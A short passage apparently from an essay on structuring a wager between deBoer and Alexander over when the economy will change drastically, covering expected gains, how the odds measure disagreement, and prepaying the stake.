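Each man expects to gain half the difference between their probabilities, multiplied by the total stake. This meets Keys's objection, because both believe they are getting a good deal. The expected gain also measures how much they disagree about each date. On these numbers, they disagree nearly five times as much about the mid-2030s as about the date deBoer chose.

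Risking $4,400 to win $600 is a good bet for someone who thinks he has a 95% chance of winning, though deBoer might still balk at it. If Alexander worried that money would be worthless by the time the bet was settled, deBoer could give him the $4,400 at the start, and Alexander would owe him $5,000 plus interest if the economy stayed within the new limits.
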